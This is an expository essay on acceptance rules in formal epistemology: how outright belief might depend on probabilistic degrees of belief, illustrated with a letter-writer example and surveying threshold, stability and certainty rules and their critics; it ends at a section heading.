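# Acceptance Rules: How All-or-Nothing Belief Could Depend on Degrees of Belief

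## What an acceptance rule is

An acceptance rule is a function from degrees of belief to outright belief. It takes a person's confidence about some matter, modelled as a probability distribution over the possibilities, and returns what that person simply believes.

Acceptance rules matter to epistemologists because people seem to have both all-or-nothing beliefs and degrees of belief. Genin's *Full & Partial Belief* illustrates both with the New York subway. A rider who believes that the A train is running express will plan to take it to Harlem, treating the proposition as true in her planning. But a veteran rider may also be more confident that the train will run local next weekend than that it will run local next rush hour, and that comparison requires a scale. Philosophers disagree about what exactly the scale measures (a feeling of confidence, a readiness to assent, the evidence it would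 take to change the person's mind), and an old tradition measures it by the bets a person would accept. Most philosophers model it with a number from 0 to 1, called a credence, and require a person's credences to obey the laws of probability.

Philosophers still disagree about how all-or-nothing belief and degrees of belief fit together. An acceptance rule is a particularly ambitious answer, since it implies that a person's degrees of belief fully determine what they believe.

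### The letter

Suppose someone receives an anonymous letter and is sure that exactly one of four people wrote it. Her degrees of belief are 0.50 for Ann, 0.30 for Ben, 0.15 for Cara and 0.05 for Dan.

Lin and Kelly (2012), in *A geo-logical solution to the lottery paradox, with applications to conditional logic*, define a question as a collection of answers, exactly one of which must be true. The list of four names, "Ann, Ben, Cara or Dan?", is a question in this sense, but "Ann, or a woman?" is not, because both answers could be true together.

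A proposition is the set of possibilities in which it is true. "Ann or Ben" is the set containing Ann and Ben, and "not Dan" is the set containing Ann, Ben and Cara. How finely to divide the possibilities depends on the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* describes someone who wonders who the next mayor of Vienna will be and does not care whether the mayor is left-handed, so her possibilities leave out handedness. Likewise, the letter's recipient ignores the colour of the ink. Her four possibilities yield sixteen propositions, from the empty set (a contradiction) to the full set, which she knows to be true. Her credence in a proposition is the sum of her credences in its members, so her credence in "Ann or Ben" is 0.80.

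When propositions are treated as sets of possibilities, one entails another if the first set is contained in the second. "Ann" entails "Ann or Ben", for example, and logicians call "Ann" the stronger proposition because it rules out more possibilities.

Conditioning is the standard way to update credences on evidence. It sets the credence in whatever the evidence excludes to zero and scales up the rest in proportion, so the new credence in X after learning E is the old credence in "X and E" divided by the old credence in E. If the recipient learns that Ann did not write the letter, her credence in Ann drops from 0.50 to 0, and her credences in the others rise to 0.60 for Ben, 0.30 for Cara and 0.10 for Dan. Ben is still twice as likely as Cara.

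Closure requires a person to believe whatever follows logically from her outright beliefs taken together. If the recipient believes that Ann or Ben wrote the letter and that Ben did not, she must believe that Ann did. Consistency requires that her beliefs could all be true at once. Closure is a strong idealisation, because real people miss consequences of what they believe. Dietrich and List (2019), in *The relation between degrees of belief and binary beliefs*, concede that over a large and complicated stock of propositions it amounts to logical omniscience, which is implausible to ask of anyone. It is a more plausible requirement for sixteen propositions about a letter.

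### One proposition for a whole body of belief

By closure, the recipient also believes the conjunction of everything she believes about the letter. In terms of sets, this conjunction consists of the possibilities that all her beliefs have in common. It entails each of her beliefs, and by closure she believes everything it entails. Her beliefs are therefore exactly the propositions it entails, so anyone who knows it can recover all the others. It is her strongest accepted proposition. If she is consistent, it contains at least one possibility.

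Sixteen propositions allow 65,536 collections of beliefs. Only sixteen of those obey closure, one for each proposition that could be the strongest belief, and fifteen of the sixteen are also consistent.

This makes a simple definition possible. *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (Mierzewski 2025) defines an acceptance rule as a map α from probability distributions to propositions, where α(μ) is the strongest proposition that a person with credences μ accepts. The person believes X if and only if α(μ) entails X. "Accept" and "believe" are interchangeable here. Lin and Kelly use the same definition in their work on the lottery paradox. In a companion paper, *Propositional Reasoning that Tracks Probabilistic Reasoning* (2012), they instead use the term for a function that assigns to each distribution a whole method for revising beliefs, which starts from the strongest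 accepted proposition.

Suppose, then, that some rule returns "Ann or Ben" for the recipient's credences. That single output fixes her attitude to all sixteen propositions. She believes the four that contain both Ann and Ben, disbelieves the four that contain neither, and suspends judgement on the remaining eight. A selection:

| Proposition | Credence | Her attitude if the rule returns "Ann or Ben" |
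|---|---|---|
| Ann, Ben, Cara or Dan | 1.00 | believes |
| Not Dan | 0.95 | believes |
| Not Cara | 0.85 | believes |
| Ann or Ben | 0.80 | believes |
| Not Ben | 0.70 | suspends judgement |
| Ann or Cara | 0.65 | suspends judgement |
| Ann | 0.50 | suspends judgement |
| Cara or Dan | 0.20 | disbelieves |

All her beliefs have a credence of at least 0.80, since each follows from the strongest one. Believing "Ann or Ben" does not raise her credence in it to 1. Lin and Kelly say explicitly that a person does not condition on what she accepts. On their modest view, the accepted propositions convey some features of her credences, to other people or to herself, and can serve as premises for further conclusions that she accepts in the same modest sense.

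The definition doesn't require an acceptance rule to be reasonable. A map that returned "Dan" for every distribution would be an acceptance rule, though a terrible one. So would a map that returned "Ann or Cara" for the letter. The recipient would then believe a proposition with probability 0.65 while suspending judgement on "Ann or Ben", which has probability 0.80. The philosophical problem is to say which maps are reasonable.

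Mierzewski's definition excludes some rules, though. Dietrich and List (2018), in *From degrees of belief to binary beliefs*, study belief-binarization rules, which map credences to any set of propositions, whether or not it obeys closure. The obvious proposal, to believe whatever is probable enough, is a rule of this wider kind. To fit it into Mierzewski's definition, one has to conjoin all the propositions that are probable enough, and the conjunction can be a contradiction. This problem is known as the lottery paradox.

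A simple rule, good enough for illustration, ensures that the accepted propositions don't contradict each other. Under this rule, a person adds up the credences of the answers from most to least probable, counting equally probable answers at the same time, and stops when the total reaches a cutoff c. The strongest proposition the person accepts is the disjunction of the answers counted. With c at 0.75, the recipient counts Ann (0.50) and then Ben, which brings the total to 0.80, and so accepts "Ann or Ben".

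### Rules as maps of a triangle

Suppose the recipient learns that Dan was abroad and rules him out. Conditioning on this gives Ann a probability of 0.526, Ben 0.316 and Cara 0.158. With only three answers left, we can draw an acceptance rule as a diagram.

Three probabilities that sum to 1 can be plotted as a point in an equilateral triangle. Each corner stands for certainty in one answer, with Ann at (1, 0, 0), Ben at (0, 1, 0) and Cara at (0, 0, 1). The centre gives each of them probability 1/3, and every point on the side joining Ann and Ben gives Cara probability 0. Ann's probability is the same all along any line parallel to the side opposite her corner, and it increases as the line moves towards her corner. The same holds for Ben and Cara.

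The picture also shows conditioning. If the recipient learns that Cara is innocent, her point moves directly away from Cara's corner to the opposite side, at (0.625, 0.375, 0). It moves this way because conditioning keeps the odds between Ann and Ben fixed, and the points with those odds lie on a line through Cara's corner.

An acceptance rule divides this triangle into regions according to what it returns at each point. The simple rule with its cutoff at 0.75 returns a single answer in a small triangle at each corner, where that answer alone reaches 0.75. In a triangle in the middle, every answer has more than 0.25, so no two together reach the cutoff and the rule returns all three. The rest of the space, ties aside, consists of three regions where the rule returns a pair. The recipient's point is in the region for "Ann or Ben". If she learns that Ben is innocent, the point moves to (0.769,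 0, 0.231), which is inside Ann's corner triangle, and she comes to believe that Ann wrote the letter.

Lin and Kelly call the set of points at which a person accepts a proposition its acceptance zone. These zones overlap. For example, a person who accepts "Ann" also accepts "Ann or Ben", so the zone for "Ann" lies inside the zone for "Ann or Ben". Most of their diagrams avoid the overlap by labelling each point with only the strongest proposition accepted there.

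The picture earns its keep when one wants to state general conditions on rules. In *Propositional Reasoning that Tracks Probabilistic Reasoning*, Lin and Kelly count a rule as sensible only if it meets four:

- At no point does the rule return a contradiction.
- Each answer has a zone with some area to it, so that belief in an answer does not require one exact distribution.
- Some disjunction, such as "Ann or Ben", is the strongest accepted proposition over a region with area, so that the rule does not force an opinion on a full answer almost everywhere.
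- Moving in a straight line from a point where the rule returns "Ann" towards Ann's corner never leads out of the zone for "Ann".

The simple rule meets all four requirements, which suggests that they are not hard to meet. With the original four suspects, the triangle becomes a tetrahedron with one corner for each suspect, and the rest of the account stays the same.

### A function or a constraint

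If belief is a function of credence, then people with the same credences, and the same settings for whatever else the rule uses, have the same beliefs. For example, two recipients who assign the same credences of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 to the four people who might have written the letter, and who both use the simple rule at 0.75, must have the same beliefs about who wrote it. The claim is normally about rational people, so a recipient who is too tired to draw an obvious conclusion is not a counterexample.

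On a weaker view, credences rule out some belief states but are compatible with several others. Dietrich and List (2019) make the contrast precise. They start with a relation that specifies which pairs of credences and beliefs are rationally compatible, and they call it functional when each set of credences is compatible with at most one set of beliefs. An acceptance rule is a functional relation that also requires beliefs to obey closure.

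One of Dietrich and List's examples shows how much room the weaker view can leave. In it, a closed body of beliefs is compatible with a person's credences as long as the conjunction of those beliefs has a credence above some cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.60, six of the fifteen consistent belief states about the letter pass, including "Ann or Ben" at 0.80, "not Ben" at 0.70, "Ann or Cara" at 0.65 and the state of having no opinion at all. Dietrich and List also consider a stricter version that admits only belief states to which nothing can be added without the conjunction's credence falling to the cutoff or below. Only "Ann or Ben" and "Ann or Cara" meet this condition. Two recipients with the same credences and cutoff could therefore suspect different pairs of people and both conform. To get a function, we need a further instruction, such as preferring the candidate with the higher credence,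 which selects "Ann or Ben".

Leitgeb's stability theory, the best-known account in this area, comes in a version that is an acceptance rule and a version that is not. In *Comparing the Theories*, a set of slides comparing his account with Lin and Kelly's, Leitgeb (2012) describes their theory as reducing belief to probability and his own as a set of constraints on pairs of beliefs and degrees of belief. His theory becomes reductive only with an added axiom requiring the person to believe as much as the constraints allow. An appendix to Leitgeb's *The Stability of Belief* offers two arguments that rational belief does not even supervene on probability. Belief supervenes on credence if there can be no difference in belief without some difference in credence. This is weaker than reduction, which would make a belief nothing over and above a pattern of credences, and Dietrich and List (2018)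 treat the two separately. An acceptance rule with no other parameters to set implies supervenience, but whether it also implies reduction needs further argument.

### Parameters

Few acceptance rules use credences alone. The simple rule also needs a cutoff and a list of answers. Such additional inputs are parameters. On Mierzewski's account, an acceptance rule presupposes that belief depends functionally on credence, possibly with other parameters in the background. Thresholds are the most common parameter. Another is the question being asked, and under some rules the same credences yield different beliefs when the question changes. Values may be a third, since Genin reports that some theorists think a person's credences determine their beliefs only in combination with their preferences.

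The strength of the functional claim depends on who or what sets the parameter. If the cutoff is 0.75 for everyone, the claim is at its strongest, and any two people with the same credences and the same question before them must have the same beliefs. If each person has her own cutoff, a cautious recipient at 0.90 believes only that Dan did not write the letter, while a bolder one at 0.75 believes that Ann or Ben did. The claim still applies to each of them over time, since one person cannot return to the same credences and have different beliefs. If the cutoff varies with context, as in the version of the threshold view that Rott (2017) describes in *Stability and Scepticism in the Modelling of Doxastic States*, the claim fails even for one person over time. The recipient might believe "Ann or Ben" over lunch and, with the same credences, suspend judgement when her employer asks for a name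 to put in a disciplinary file.

A parameter can also depend on the credences themselves. Dietrich and List observe that in Leitgeb's account, belief corresponds to a high enough credence, but the threshold may vary with the person's whole credence distribution. If a fixed procedure computes the threshold from the credences, belief still supervenes on credence, although the rule may be harder to motivate. If the credences only narrow down the eligible thresholds and the person picks one, they constrain belief without determining it. According to Staffel, writers on stability differ on roughly this point: Arló-Costa and Pedersen let the strongest available proposition set the threshold, whereas Leitgeb's 2014 and 2015 papers leave open how a context sets it.

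Each parameter that can vary weakens the claim that credences settle belief, and enough of them leave it nearly empty. Under the simple rule, varying the cutoff produces only four belief states from the recipient's credences of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05: "Ann", "Ann or Ben", "not Dan" and no opinion. The rule excludes the other eleven consistent states. A more flexible rule multiplies each suspect's credence by a weight before ranking, perhaps to reflect how much it would matter to overlook that person. If the four weights and the cutoff can all vary, the same credences can produce any of the fifteen states, including the belief that Dan did it. The same credences and parameters would still give the same beliefs, but a defender of the claim could explain any difference in belief between two people with the same credences by positing different weights. The functional claim therefore has content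 only to the extent that something independent of the beliefs fixes the parameters.

Leitgeb makes this kind of objection to Lin and Kelly. His own theory needs a single threshold. Theirs compares answers in pairs, and its general form can have a separate threshold for each ordered pair. With eight answers that makes 56 thresholds, and Leitgeb asks where they are supposed to come from. With the four suspects it would be twelve. Lin and Kelly also have a symmetric version that uses one threshold for every pair, so the objection is to the general form.

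## Why degrees of belief might settle what one believes

Philosophers can mean different things when they say that credence settles belief. Suppose the letter's recipient has a credence of 0.80 in "Ann or Ben", and the correct acceptance rule, whatever it is, returns "Ann or Ben" for her credences. Yet she does not seem to believe it. What has gone wrong?

Suppose the recipient of a letter is very confident that Ann or Ben wrote it, but doesn't seem to believe that one of them did. According to the constitutive claim, believing something just is being confident enough of it, so she does believe that Ann or Ben wrote the letter, even if she thinks she doesn't. This claim is about what belief is, so it covers muddled people as well as rational ones. According to the normative claim, her situation is possible but irrational, because her confidence and her beliefs ought to fit together. According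 to the summary claim, belief is a compact description of a person's credences, useful for planning and for talking to others, and she merely lacks that description.

*Belief, Certainty and Vagueness* distinguishes a constitutive and a normative version of the simple view that belief corresponds to credence above a threshold. The constitutive claim is that a person believes something if and only if her credence in it is high enough, and the normative claim is that believing it is rational if and only if that much confidence in it is rational.

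If the constitutive claim is true, the normative one adds little, because anyone with rational credences would automatically have the beliefs that go with them and could not break a further rule about matching the two. The normative claim does not imply the constitutive one, just as a bank's ledger ought to match the cash in its vault but isn't itself cash. The summary claim is the weakest, since a set of credences can have more than one accurate summary. For example, "Ann or Ben" and "not Dan" both describe the recipient's credences fairly. Deriving an acceptance rule from the summary claim therefore requires some reason to prefer one summary to the others.

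### Belief as a level of confidence

Richard Foley, the epistemologist who named the threshold view the "Lockean thesis", defends the constitutive claim by looking at how people talk. They describe one another as nearly certain, fairly confident or doubtful, and also as believing, disbelieving or suspending judgement. Foley takes talk of belief to be a rougher way of sorting the same levels of confidence. On this view "believes" works much as "tall" does. Everyone's height and the standard for being tall together settle who is tall, and no further fact is needed.

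The comparison shows what dependence would look like, but not that belief depends on confidence alone. Whether a coat is a bargain, for example, depends on its quality as well as its price, so two coats at the same price need not both be bargains. Foley also needs the premise that only confidence matters when we call an attitude a belief, and anyone who thinks the type of evidence matters too will reject that premise. Sorting propositions one at a time doesn't support closure either, and Foley gives closure up.

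Another argument for the constitutive claim starts from history. In *Are Credences Different from Beliefs?* (2022), Clarke and Staffel debate whether credences and beliefs are the same kind of thing. Clarke says that belief is a special case of credence, as a circle is a special case of an ellipse. On his account, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who developed the modern theory of degrees of belief in the 1920s and 1930s, were generalising the familiar notion of belief. Someone who believes a claim acts as if it were true, while someone with a middling credence in it does so in some choices but not in others. Ramsey showed how to work out a person's credences from such choices, provided her preferences are orderly enough.

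Clarke compares this with an imaginary country that reforms marriage so that it comes in degrees, with traditional marriage as the maximum. The lawmakers then have trouble deciding which degree an ordinary unregistered couple has reached. The argument from history faces the same difficulty. It gives some reason to think beliefs and credences belong to one family, but it leaves open which credences amount to a belief. The purpose for which Ramsey and de Finetti introduced a concept also cannot establish what goes on in people's heads. In her reply, Staffel insists on separating the mental states from the numbers philosophers use to model them.

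Scott Sturgeon also treats coarse attitudes as derived from fine ones. The way we explain action gives this view some support. Say the recipient goes upstairs to confront Ann and Ben. We can explain this by her belief that one of them wrote the letter, or by her credence of 0.80 that one of them did. Both explanations seem right, and they don't compete as two separate causes would. If belief consists in being confident enough, they describe the same cause. If belief and credence are separate states, we still have to explain why they so reliably lead to the same actions.

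But beliefs and degrees of belief do not always favor the same action. A man who believes he locked the front door may still go back to check, and his small remaining doubt explains this better than his belief does. When belief and credence favor the same action, a general habit of keeping beliefs in line with credences would explain the agreement just as well as identity would. So the argument from action also gives some support to the normative claim, and it can't settle whether that claim or the identity claim is correct.

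Sturgeon belongs to a group that Wheeler (2014), in *Character Matching and the Locke Pocket of Belief*, calls Harmonious Lockeans, who hope to reconcile belief with credence on terms a probabilist could accept. Wheeler offers a counterexample to Sturgeon's proposal that a person's attitude should match her evidence in character. He also reports an older complaint, traced to probabilists like Richard Jeffrey, that the threshold view lets people throw away good information. The complaint is easy to answer if belief-talk is only a rough way of describing confidence, since we can call someone tall and still know his exact height. It is harder to answer if people reason from their beliefs and leave the credences out.

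### The Bayesian challenge

Standard decision theory doesn't use outright belief. For each act, a person multiplies the value of each possible outcome by their credence that the act would lead to it, and adds up the results. They then pick the act with the highest total. Jeffrey wrote in 1970 that Ramsey had "sucked the marrow out of the ordinary notion" of belief to nourish a better one. He added that something of value might be left in the ordinary notion, but that he had not seen it clearly.

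In 1996 Mark Kaplan named the Bayesian challenge, which, as Genin quotes him, is to say exactly how an account of rational human activity would be poorer without belief. Robert Stalnaker, who was more sympathetic to all-or-nothing attitudes, had already asked a similar question in 1984. If probability already guides action, what is the point of giving very probable propositions "the honorific title 'accepted'"?

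The challenge is especially awkward for anyone who thinks that credence settles belief. If beliefs are a function of credences alone, they can't contain any information that the credences lack, so any benefit of having beliefs as well must come from leaving information out.

Foley replies that reports, manuals and textbooks would be unusable if every sentence came with its own probability. Readers want the author to take a stand where the evidence allows it and to hold back where it doesn't. Even when people want probabilities, he argues, they work them out "against a backdrop of black-and-white assumptions", for example that the die is not weighted or that the deck of cards is standard.

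The point about manuals is good, but it supports only the summary claim. It shows that people need to speak categorically, which someone with only credences could do by asserting whatever she found probable enough. As for the backdrop, Arlo-Costa, in *Degrees of Belief*, a review of the collection that contains Foley's essay, objects that Foley has overlooked an option. Foley writes as if we must either define belief by high probability or do without it, but de Finetti took certainty as a basic notion alongside probability. On his view, what a person is certain of determines the possibilities, and probability is then distributed over them.

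The letter example has this structure, because the recipient's credences presuppose that one of the four people wrote it. No rule applied to those credences could explain how she came to assume this. On de Finetti's view, then, an acceptance rule explains the beliefs a person forms within a set of possibilities, but not her attitude to the set itself.

A more direct reply is that belief saves effort. Staffel's *How Do Beliefs Simplify Reasoning?* gives the example of someone who wonders whether it will rain during a tennis match but can't remember where the match is. Her credences are 0.48 for New York, 0.48 for Boston and 0.04 for Los Angeles, and her credences in rain given each city are 0.7, 0.9 and 0.1. The exact calculation weights each credence in rain by her credence in the city and gives 0.772. If she instead takes it for granted that the match is in New York or Boston, she can average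 0.7 and 0.9 to get 0.8. She has one fewer city to consider, and her answer is off by only 0.028.

The tennis fan still uses credences for everything except Los Angeles. Hanti Lin's 2013 theory goes further and starts from beliefs and desires alone. Leonard Savage had proved in the 1950s that a person whose preferences between acts obey certain axioms chooses as if maximising expected value under some assignment of probabilities. Genin reports that Lin proved a similar theorem relating full beliefs, desires about outcomes and preferences between acts, without using probabilities. This answers Stalnaker's question fairly directly by giving belief a role in guiding action.

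Decisions made in this way do not always agree with the Bayesian's. Suppose the recipient can pin a reply to the noticeboard upstairs, where only Ann and Ben work, or throw it away. A reply that reaches the writer is worth 1 to her, a reply that misses the writer is worth −L because of the embarrassment, and throwing it away is worth 0. If she reasons from her belief that Ann or Ben wrote the letter, she pins the reply up. But her credence that one of them wrote it is 0.80, so the expected value of pinning it up is 0.80 − 0.20L, which is positive only if L is below 4. If L is above 4, she would throw the reply away if she reasoned from her credences. Someone who reasons from beliefs therefore needs some way to tell when to stop relying on them, and a theory of decision from beliefs alone does not obviously provide one.

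Genin adds that the burden of proof may fall on defenders of belief only by historical accident. If somebody had worked out a theory of decision based on beliefs first, defenders of credence might now have to explain what credences add. This seems right, but a defender of belief still has to explain how reasoning with beliefs and reasoning with credences fit together in one person.

### Beliefs by day, credences by night

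Lin and Kelly want beliefs that a person can reason with directly, without constantly consulting the probabilities. If people must use the probabilities to correct their beliefs whenever they learn something new, the beliefs are "mere, epiphenomenal shadows cast by the underlying probabilities", and having them helps very little.

Genin illustrates this with two cognitive systems. One handles probabilities. It is precise but slow and takes a lot of effort, and a person uses it for matters like planning her retirement. The other handles beliefs, and it is quick and good enough for shopping or choosing a restaurant. On Monday a person wakes with beliefs that match her credences. During the day she revises only her beliefs. Overnight the probabilistic system conditions her credences on everything she learned, and before she wakes on Tuesday an acceptance rule produces a set of beliefs from the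 new credences. Ideally, these are the beliefs she went to sleep with.

Reasoning from existing beliefs can lead to a conclusion that the rule does not support once credences are updated. Suppose the recipient uses the simple rule with a cutoff of 0.75, so that on Monday morning she believes "Ann or Ben". At lunch she learns that Ann is innocent and concludes from her existing belief that Ben wrote the letter. Overnight her credence in Ben rises only to 0.60. This is below the cutoff, so the rule includes Cara too, and on Tuesday she wakes up believing only that it was Ben or Cara. She has lost her belief that Ben wrote the letter, although she has learned nothing new since lunch on Monday.

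Lin and Kelly say that a method of revising beliefs tracks conditioning when it always yields the same beliefs as conditioning one's credences and then applying the acceptance rule. They show that some combinations of rule and method do this. A person without such a combination must either repeatedly recompute her beliefs from her credences, which takes a lot of work, or let the two diverge.

This is a good reason to keep beliefs and credences coordinated, but it doesn't show that credences settle beliefs. Genin's picture already includes an acceptance rule, which operates just before the agent wakes. The problems caused by drift between beliefs and credences give us reason to prefer some rules and methods over others, if we have a rule at all. Someone who doubts that we have one could coordinate the two differently, for example by keeping the day's conclusions fixed and adjusting the credences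 to fit them.

Staffel raises a deeper difficulty for the idea that beliefs exist to save effort. When the tennis fan rules out Los Angeles, she also has to rescale her other credences, from 0.48 to 0.50 each. Staffel calls this pseudo-conditionalization, since the person does the arithmetic of conditioning after deciding to ignore a possibility, without having learned that it is false. This is trivial with three cities but very demanding with a realistic number of opinions, and people would have to do it whenever a change of context led them to take different things for granted. Beliefs would then save people one calculation but require another that might be harder.

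She answers that people don't do it. They use easier methods, which sometimes leave them with attitudes that don't cohere. She concludes that if the main purpose of belief is to simplify reasoning, beliefs can't be subject to ideal standards so demanding that meeting them would defeat that purpose. The summary claim and the normative claim are therefore in tension, though they seem to support each other. The stronger the case that beliefs save effort, the harder it is to insist that they match credences exactly.

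A defender of acceptance rules can reply that the hard work happens overnight, when nobody is waiting for an answer, or that the rule is a standard for judging beliefs, not a procedure for forming them. The first reply is speculation about how minds work, and Genin offers the overnight story only as a way to understand the requirement. The second is more promising, but it needs a reason to accept the standard other than the usefulness of simple beliefs.

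### Credence from belief

All these arguments explain beliefs in terms of credences. In his 1986 book *Change in View*, Gilbert Harman instead explained degrees of belief in terms of all-or-nothing beliefs. He thought that people hold explicit beliefs in a yes-or-no fashion and have very few explicit degrees of belief. On his view, the strength of a belief is a by-product of how people revise their beliefs. One belief is stronger than another if it would be harder to give up, perhaps because giving it up would force more changes to other beliefs.

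Harman thought that reasoning with credences would be hopelessly complicated in any case. To condition on a piece of evidence, a person needs a prior probability for the conjunction of that evidence and the proposition she wants to update. He calculated that if any of ten pieces of evidence might turn out true or false, she would need stored probabilities for over a thousand combinations for each proposition she cares about. Staffel (2013), in *Can there be reasoning with degrees of belief?*, answers that a person could work out the conditional credences when the evidence arrives. The letter's recipient, for example, could take account of Ann's innocence by rescaling three numbers, without a stored table. Staffel adds that people may well use shortcuts, and that much of this processing happens automatically, outside the narrow limits of conscious attention.

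Harman's account of belief strength has trouble with middling credences. Someone at the races may have a credence of 0.5 that a certain horse will win without believing that it will win or that it won't. Keith Frankish objected that, on Harman's view, this credence would have to be the strength of a belief the person doesn't have.

Staffel's own counterexample uses a jar of red and black marbles in unknown proportions. You will draw two million marbles, replacing each one. In one case you have drawn twenty so far, 19 of them black, and your credence that the last marble will be black is 0.95. In the other you have drawn a million, 900,000 of them black, and your credence is 0.90. If you then draw twenty red marbles in a row, the share of black in the small sample falls from 0.95 to 0.475 (19 in 40), and your confidence drops sharply. In the large sample the share falls only from 0.90 to about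 0.89998. The higher credence is much easier to change, so how confident a person is differs from how strongly her confidence resists new evidence.

Genin notes that Harman could reply that in both cases you have a full belief about the objective chance of drawing black. That seems plausible after a million draws, but after twenty it would be rash to believe outright that the chance is 0.95, even though 0.95 may still be a sensible credence about the last marble.

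The credence-first view can account for the marble cases, even though a single credence doesn't show how easily it would change. An acceptance rule takes into account a person's whole credence distribution, including her credences about what she will draw along the way. Those differ greatly between the two cases, so a rule can treat the cases differently.

A more recent belief-first view has a better answer to the races. Lennertz (2025), in *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*, defends the view that every credence is a thought about evidential probability, that is, about how strongly the evidence supports something. If Amy has a credence of 0.5 that her package has arrived, she thinks that its arrival is 50% probable on the evidence. This makes sense of complicated thoughts, such as that the package is probably there if the mailman is more likely than not to be back from holiday, because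 the complexity is in what she thinks. It might also explain why credences should obey the laws of probability, since someone who is 75% confident of a proposition and 75% confident of its negation would have inconsistent thoughts. Lennertz concedes that this explanation works only if the ordinary notion of probability has the same structure as the mathematical one.

The best-known objection comes from Jason Konek. A reliable mathematician tells Amy that her package has arrived if and only if a certain mathematical statement is true, and she can't tell whether it is. She knows that her evidence settles whether the package has arrived, so the evidential probability that it has is either 0 or 1. Even so, a credence of about 0.5 looks reasonable, though she doesn't believe that the evidential probability is 0.5.

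Lennertz replies that a thought need not be a belief. A person can also accept a claim in Michael Bratman's sense, which means relying on it in a particular context without being committed to its truth. (Acceptance rules, by contrast, return beliefs.) Amy can accept that the probability is 0.5 for the purpose of deciding whether to go home early. This handles the case, but if such acceptances count as credences, then some credences are not beliefs, and the view has moved some way from putting belief first. Lennertz also develops a version in which they don't count as credences, but then Amy does not really have the middling credence she seems to have.

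If the thesis is true, an acceptance rule still has a role, but a different one. The rule would take the recipient from thinking it 80% probable that Ann or Ben wrote the letter to thinking that Ann or Ben wrote it. The normative claim would then be about when a person may infer that something is true from the thought that it is probable.

### Two kinds of state

Dualists hold that belief and credence are both real and that neither reduces to the other. Staffel defends a version of this view in her reply to Clarke. She argues that treating a proposition as true means ignoring its negation, whereas treating it as uncertain means taking its negation into account. Nobody can do both with the same proposition at once, so the states involved must be distinct. She cites Jonathan Weisberg's 2020 work for the full argument.

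The premise is hard to deny, but the conclusion is weaker than it sounds. A single dial can set a lamp to full brightness or dim it, even though the lamp can't be in both states at once. Staffel herself allows something like this. She treats beliefs and degrees of belief as two kinds of one broader type, and recommends that if we model uncertainty with precise numbers, we model a belief as a credence of 1 that holds only within a context.

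Some dualists argue instead that rational beliefs obey logic, that rational credences obey the probability calculus, and that these norms can conflict. Clarke replies that this shows only that belief is not simply high credence. If belief is some more complicated pattern in a person's credences, as in Leitgeb's stability theory, that person's beliefs and credences can satisfy both sets of norms.

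Dualism rules out the constitutive claim, if that claim means that a belief is nothing more than a credence of the right sort. It doesn't rule out the normative claim, so a dualist can still use an acceptance rule to say which beliefs ought to accompany which credences. She does need to say what belief is for, and Jackson argues in *Settling the Unsettled* that it might have several roles in addition to those of credence. She also needs to explain why two states with different roles should match. Perhaps beliefs should depend on credences, as an acceptance rule suggests. Or perhaps both should depend on the evidence, in which case they would usually match only because they have a common source. Two bodies of evidence could then justify the same credence while only one of them justified belief, and no function of credence alone would get both cases right.

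## Believing only what is certain

Under the certainty rule, the simplest acceptance rule, a person believes exactly those propositions to which she gives credence 1. Her strongest accepted proposition is the set of all possibilities with a credence above zero, which is also the result of the simple rule when its cutoff is raised to 1. In the letter example, this set is "Ann, Ben, Cara or Dan", so the recipient believes only what she took for granted when she first asked who wrote it. She can't rule out Dan because she gives him a credence of 0.05, and she couldn't rule him out even if that credence were 0.00005.

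The rule is attractive because it needs no parameter. Anyone who puts the threshold for belief at 0.75 has to explain why it isn't 0.749. Keefe, in *Belief, Certainty and Vagueness*, rejects the rule but counts this as a central reason people hold it, since 1 is the only point on the upper part of the scale that isn't an arbitrary choice. What the rule lets someone believe also doesn't depend on how the question divides the possibilities. The recipient's credence in "not Dan" is 0.95, so she doesn't believe it, whether her options are the four names or only "Dan" and "not Dan".

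Beliefs that follow the rule are always consistent and closed, at least when there are finitely many possibilities. A contradiction has credence 0, so the rule never permits believing one. If X has credence 1 and entails Y, then Y is at least as probable and also has credence 1. If X and Y both have credence 1, their negations have credence 0, so the credence that at least one is false is also 0, and "X and Y" has credence 1. With a lower threshold, this last step can fail because small doubts about X and Y add up.

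In 1986 Peter Gärdenfors proved that the rule also handles new evidence well. He had helped create the AGM theory (named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson), the standard account of how all-or-nothing beliefs should change. One of the theory's postulates requires a person to believe what she learns. Another, Preservation, forbids her to drop any beliefs when the evidence is compatible with all of them. In Genin's statement of the theorem, a person who updates by conditioning and always believes exactly what has credence 1 will satisfy every AGM postulate whenever she learns evidence that had positive credence.

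When a person conditions, she scales up her credences in the remaining possibilities, which never turns a positive credence into zero. Her new strongest belief is therefore the old one with the excluded possibilities removed. If the recipient learns that Ann is innocent, she believes "Ben, Cara or Dan" whether she recalculates her credences or just crosses Ann off the list.

But the theorem doesn't cover the hard part of AGM theory, which is about what to give up when one turns out to have been wrong. Evidence that contradicts what a person believes has credence 0 under this rule, and conditioning on it would mean dividing by zero.

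### Roorda's objections

Jonathan Roorda called this the received view of how belief and credence fit together. Genin sets out the three objections Roorda made to it in *Revenge of Wolfman* (1995).

A person can fully believe that Millard Fillmore was the 13th president of the United States, that he was a US president, and that he either was or wasn't one. She can still be surer of the last, which is a logical truth, than of the first, which she learned at school. Under the certainty rule this is impossible, because she must have a credence of 1 in everything she believes.

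Suppose someone offers her a bet that pays a dollar if Fillmore was the 13th president and costs her a million dollars if he wasn't. If her credence is p, her expected gain is p − 1,000,000(1 − p) dollars, which is positive only if p is above about 0.999999. At 0.9999, she should expect to lose about 99 dollars. At credence 1, she should expect to gain a dollar, however large the possible loss. Most people would turn the bet down, and it seems odd to conclude that they never believed Fillmore was the 13th president.

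Roorda's remaining objection is that conditioning can never remove a belief. If X has credence 1, then for any evidence E the credence in "X and E" equals the credence in E, so conditioning on E leaves the credence in X at 1. Suppose the recipient hears that her cousin has been boasting about sending anonymous letters. She ought to start wondering whether the cousin wrote hers. But if she gave any credence beforehand to hearing this, conditioning on it leaves her certain that Ann, Ben, Cara or Dan wrote the letter.

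Someone could accept the first two objections and conclude that people have hardly any beliefs. Keefe objects that this would make most of what we say about each other's beliefs false, and that it would then be a mystery why such talk is so useful. This seems right to me about the ordinary word "belief", and defenders of the rule have mostly tried to avoid concluding that people have so few beliefs.

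### Starting from conditional credences

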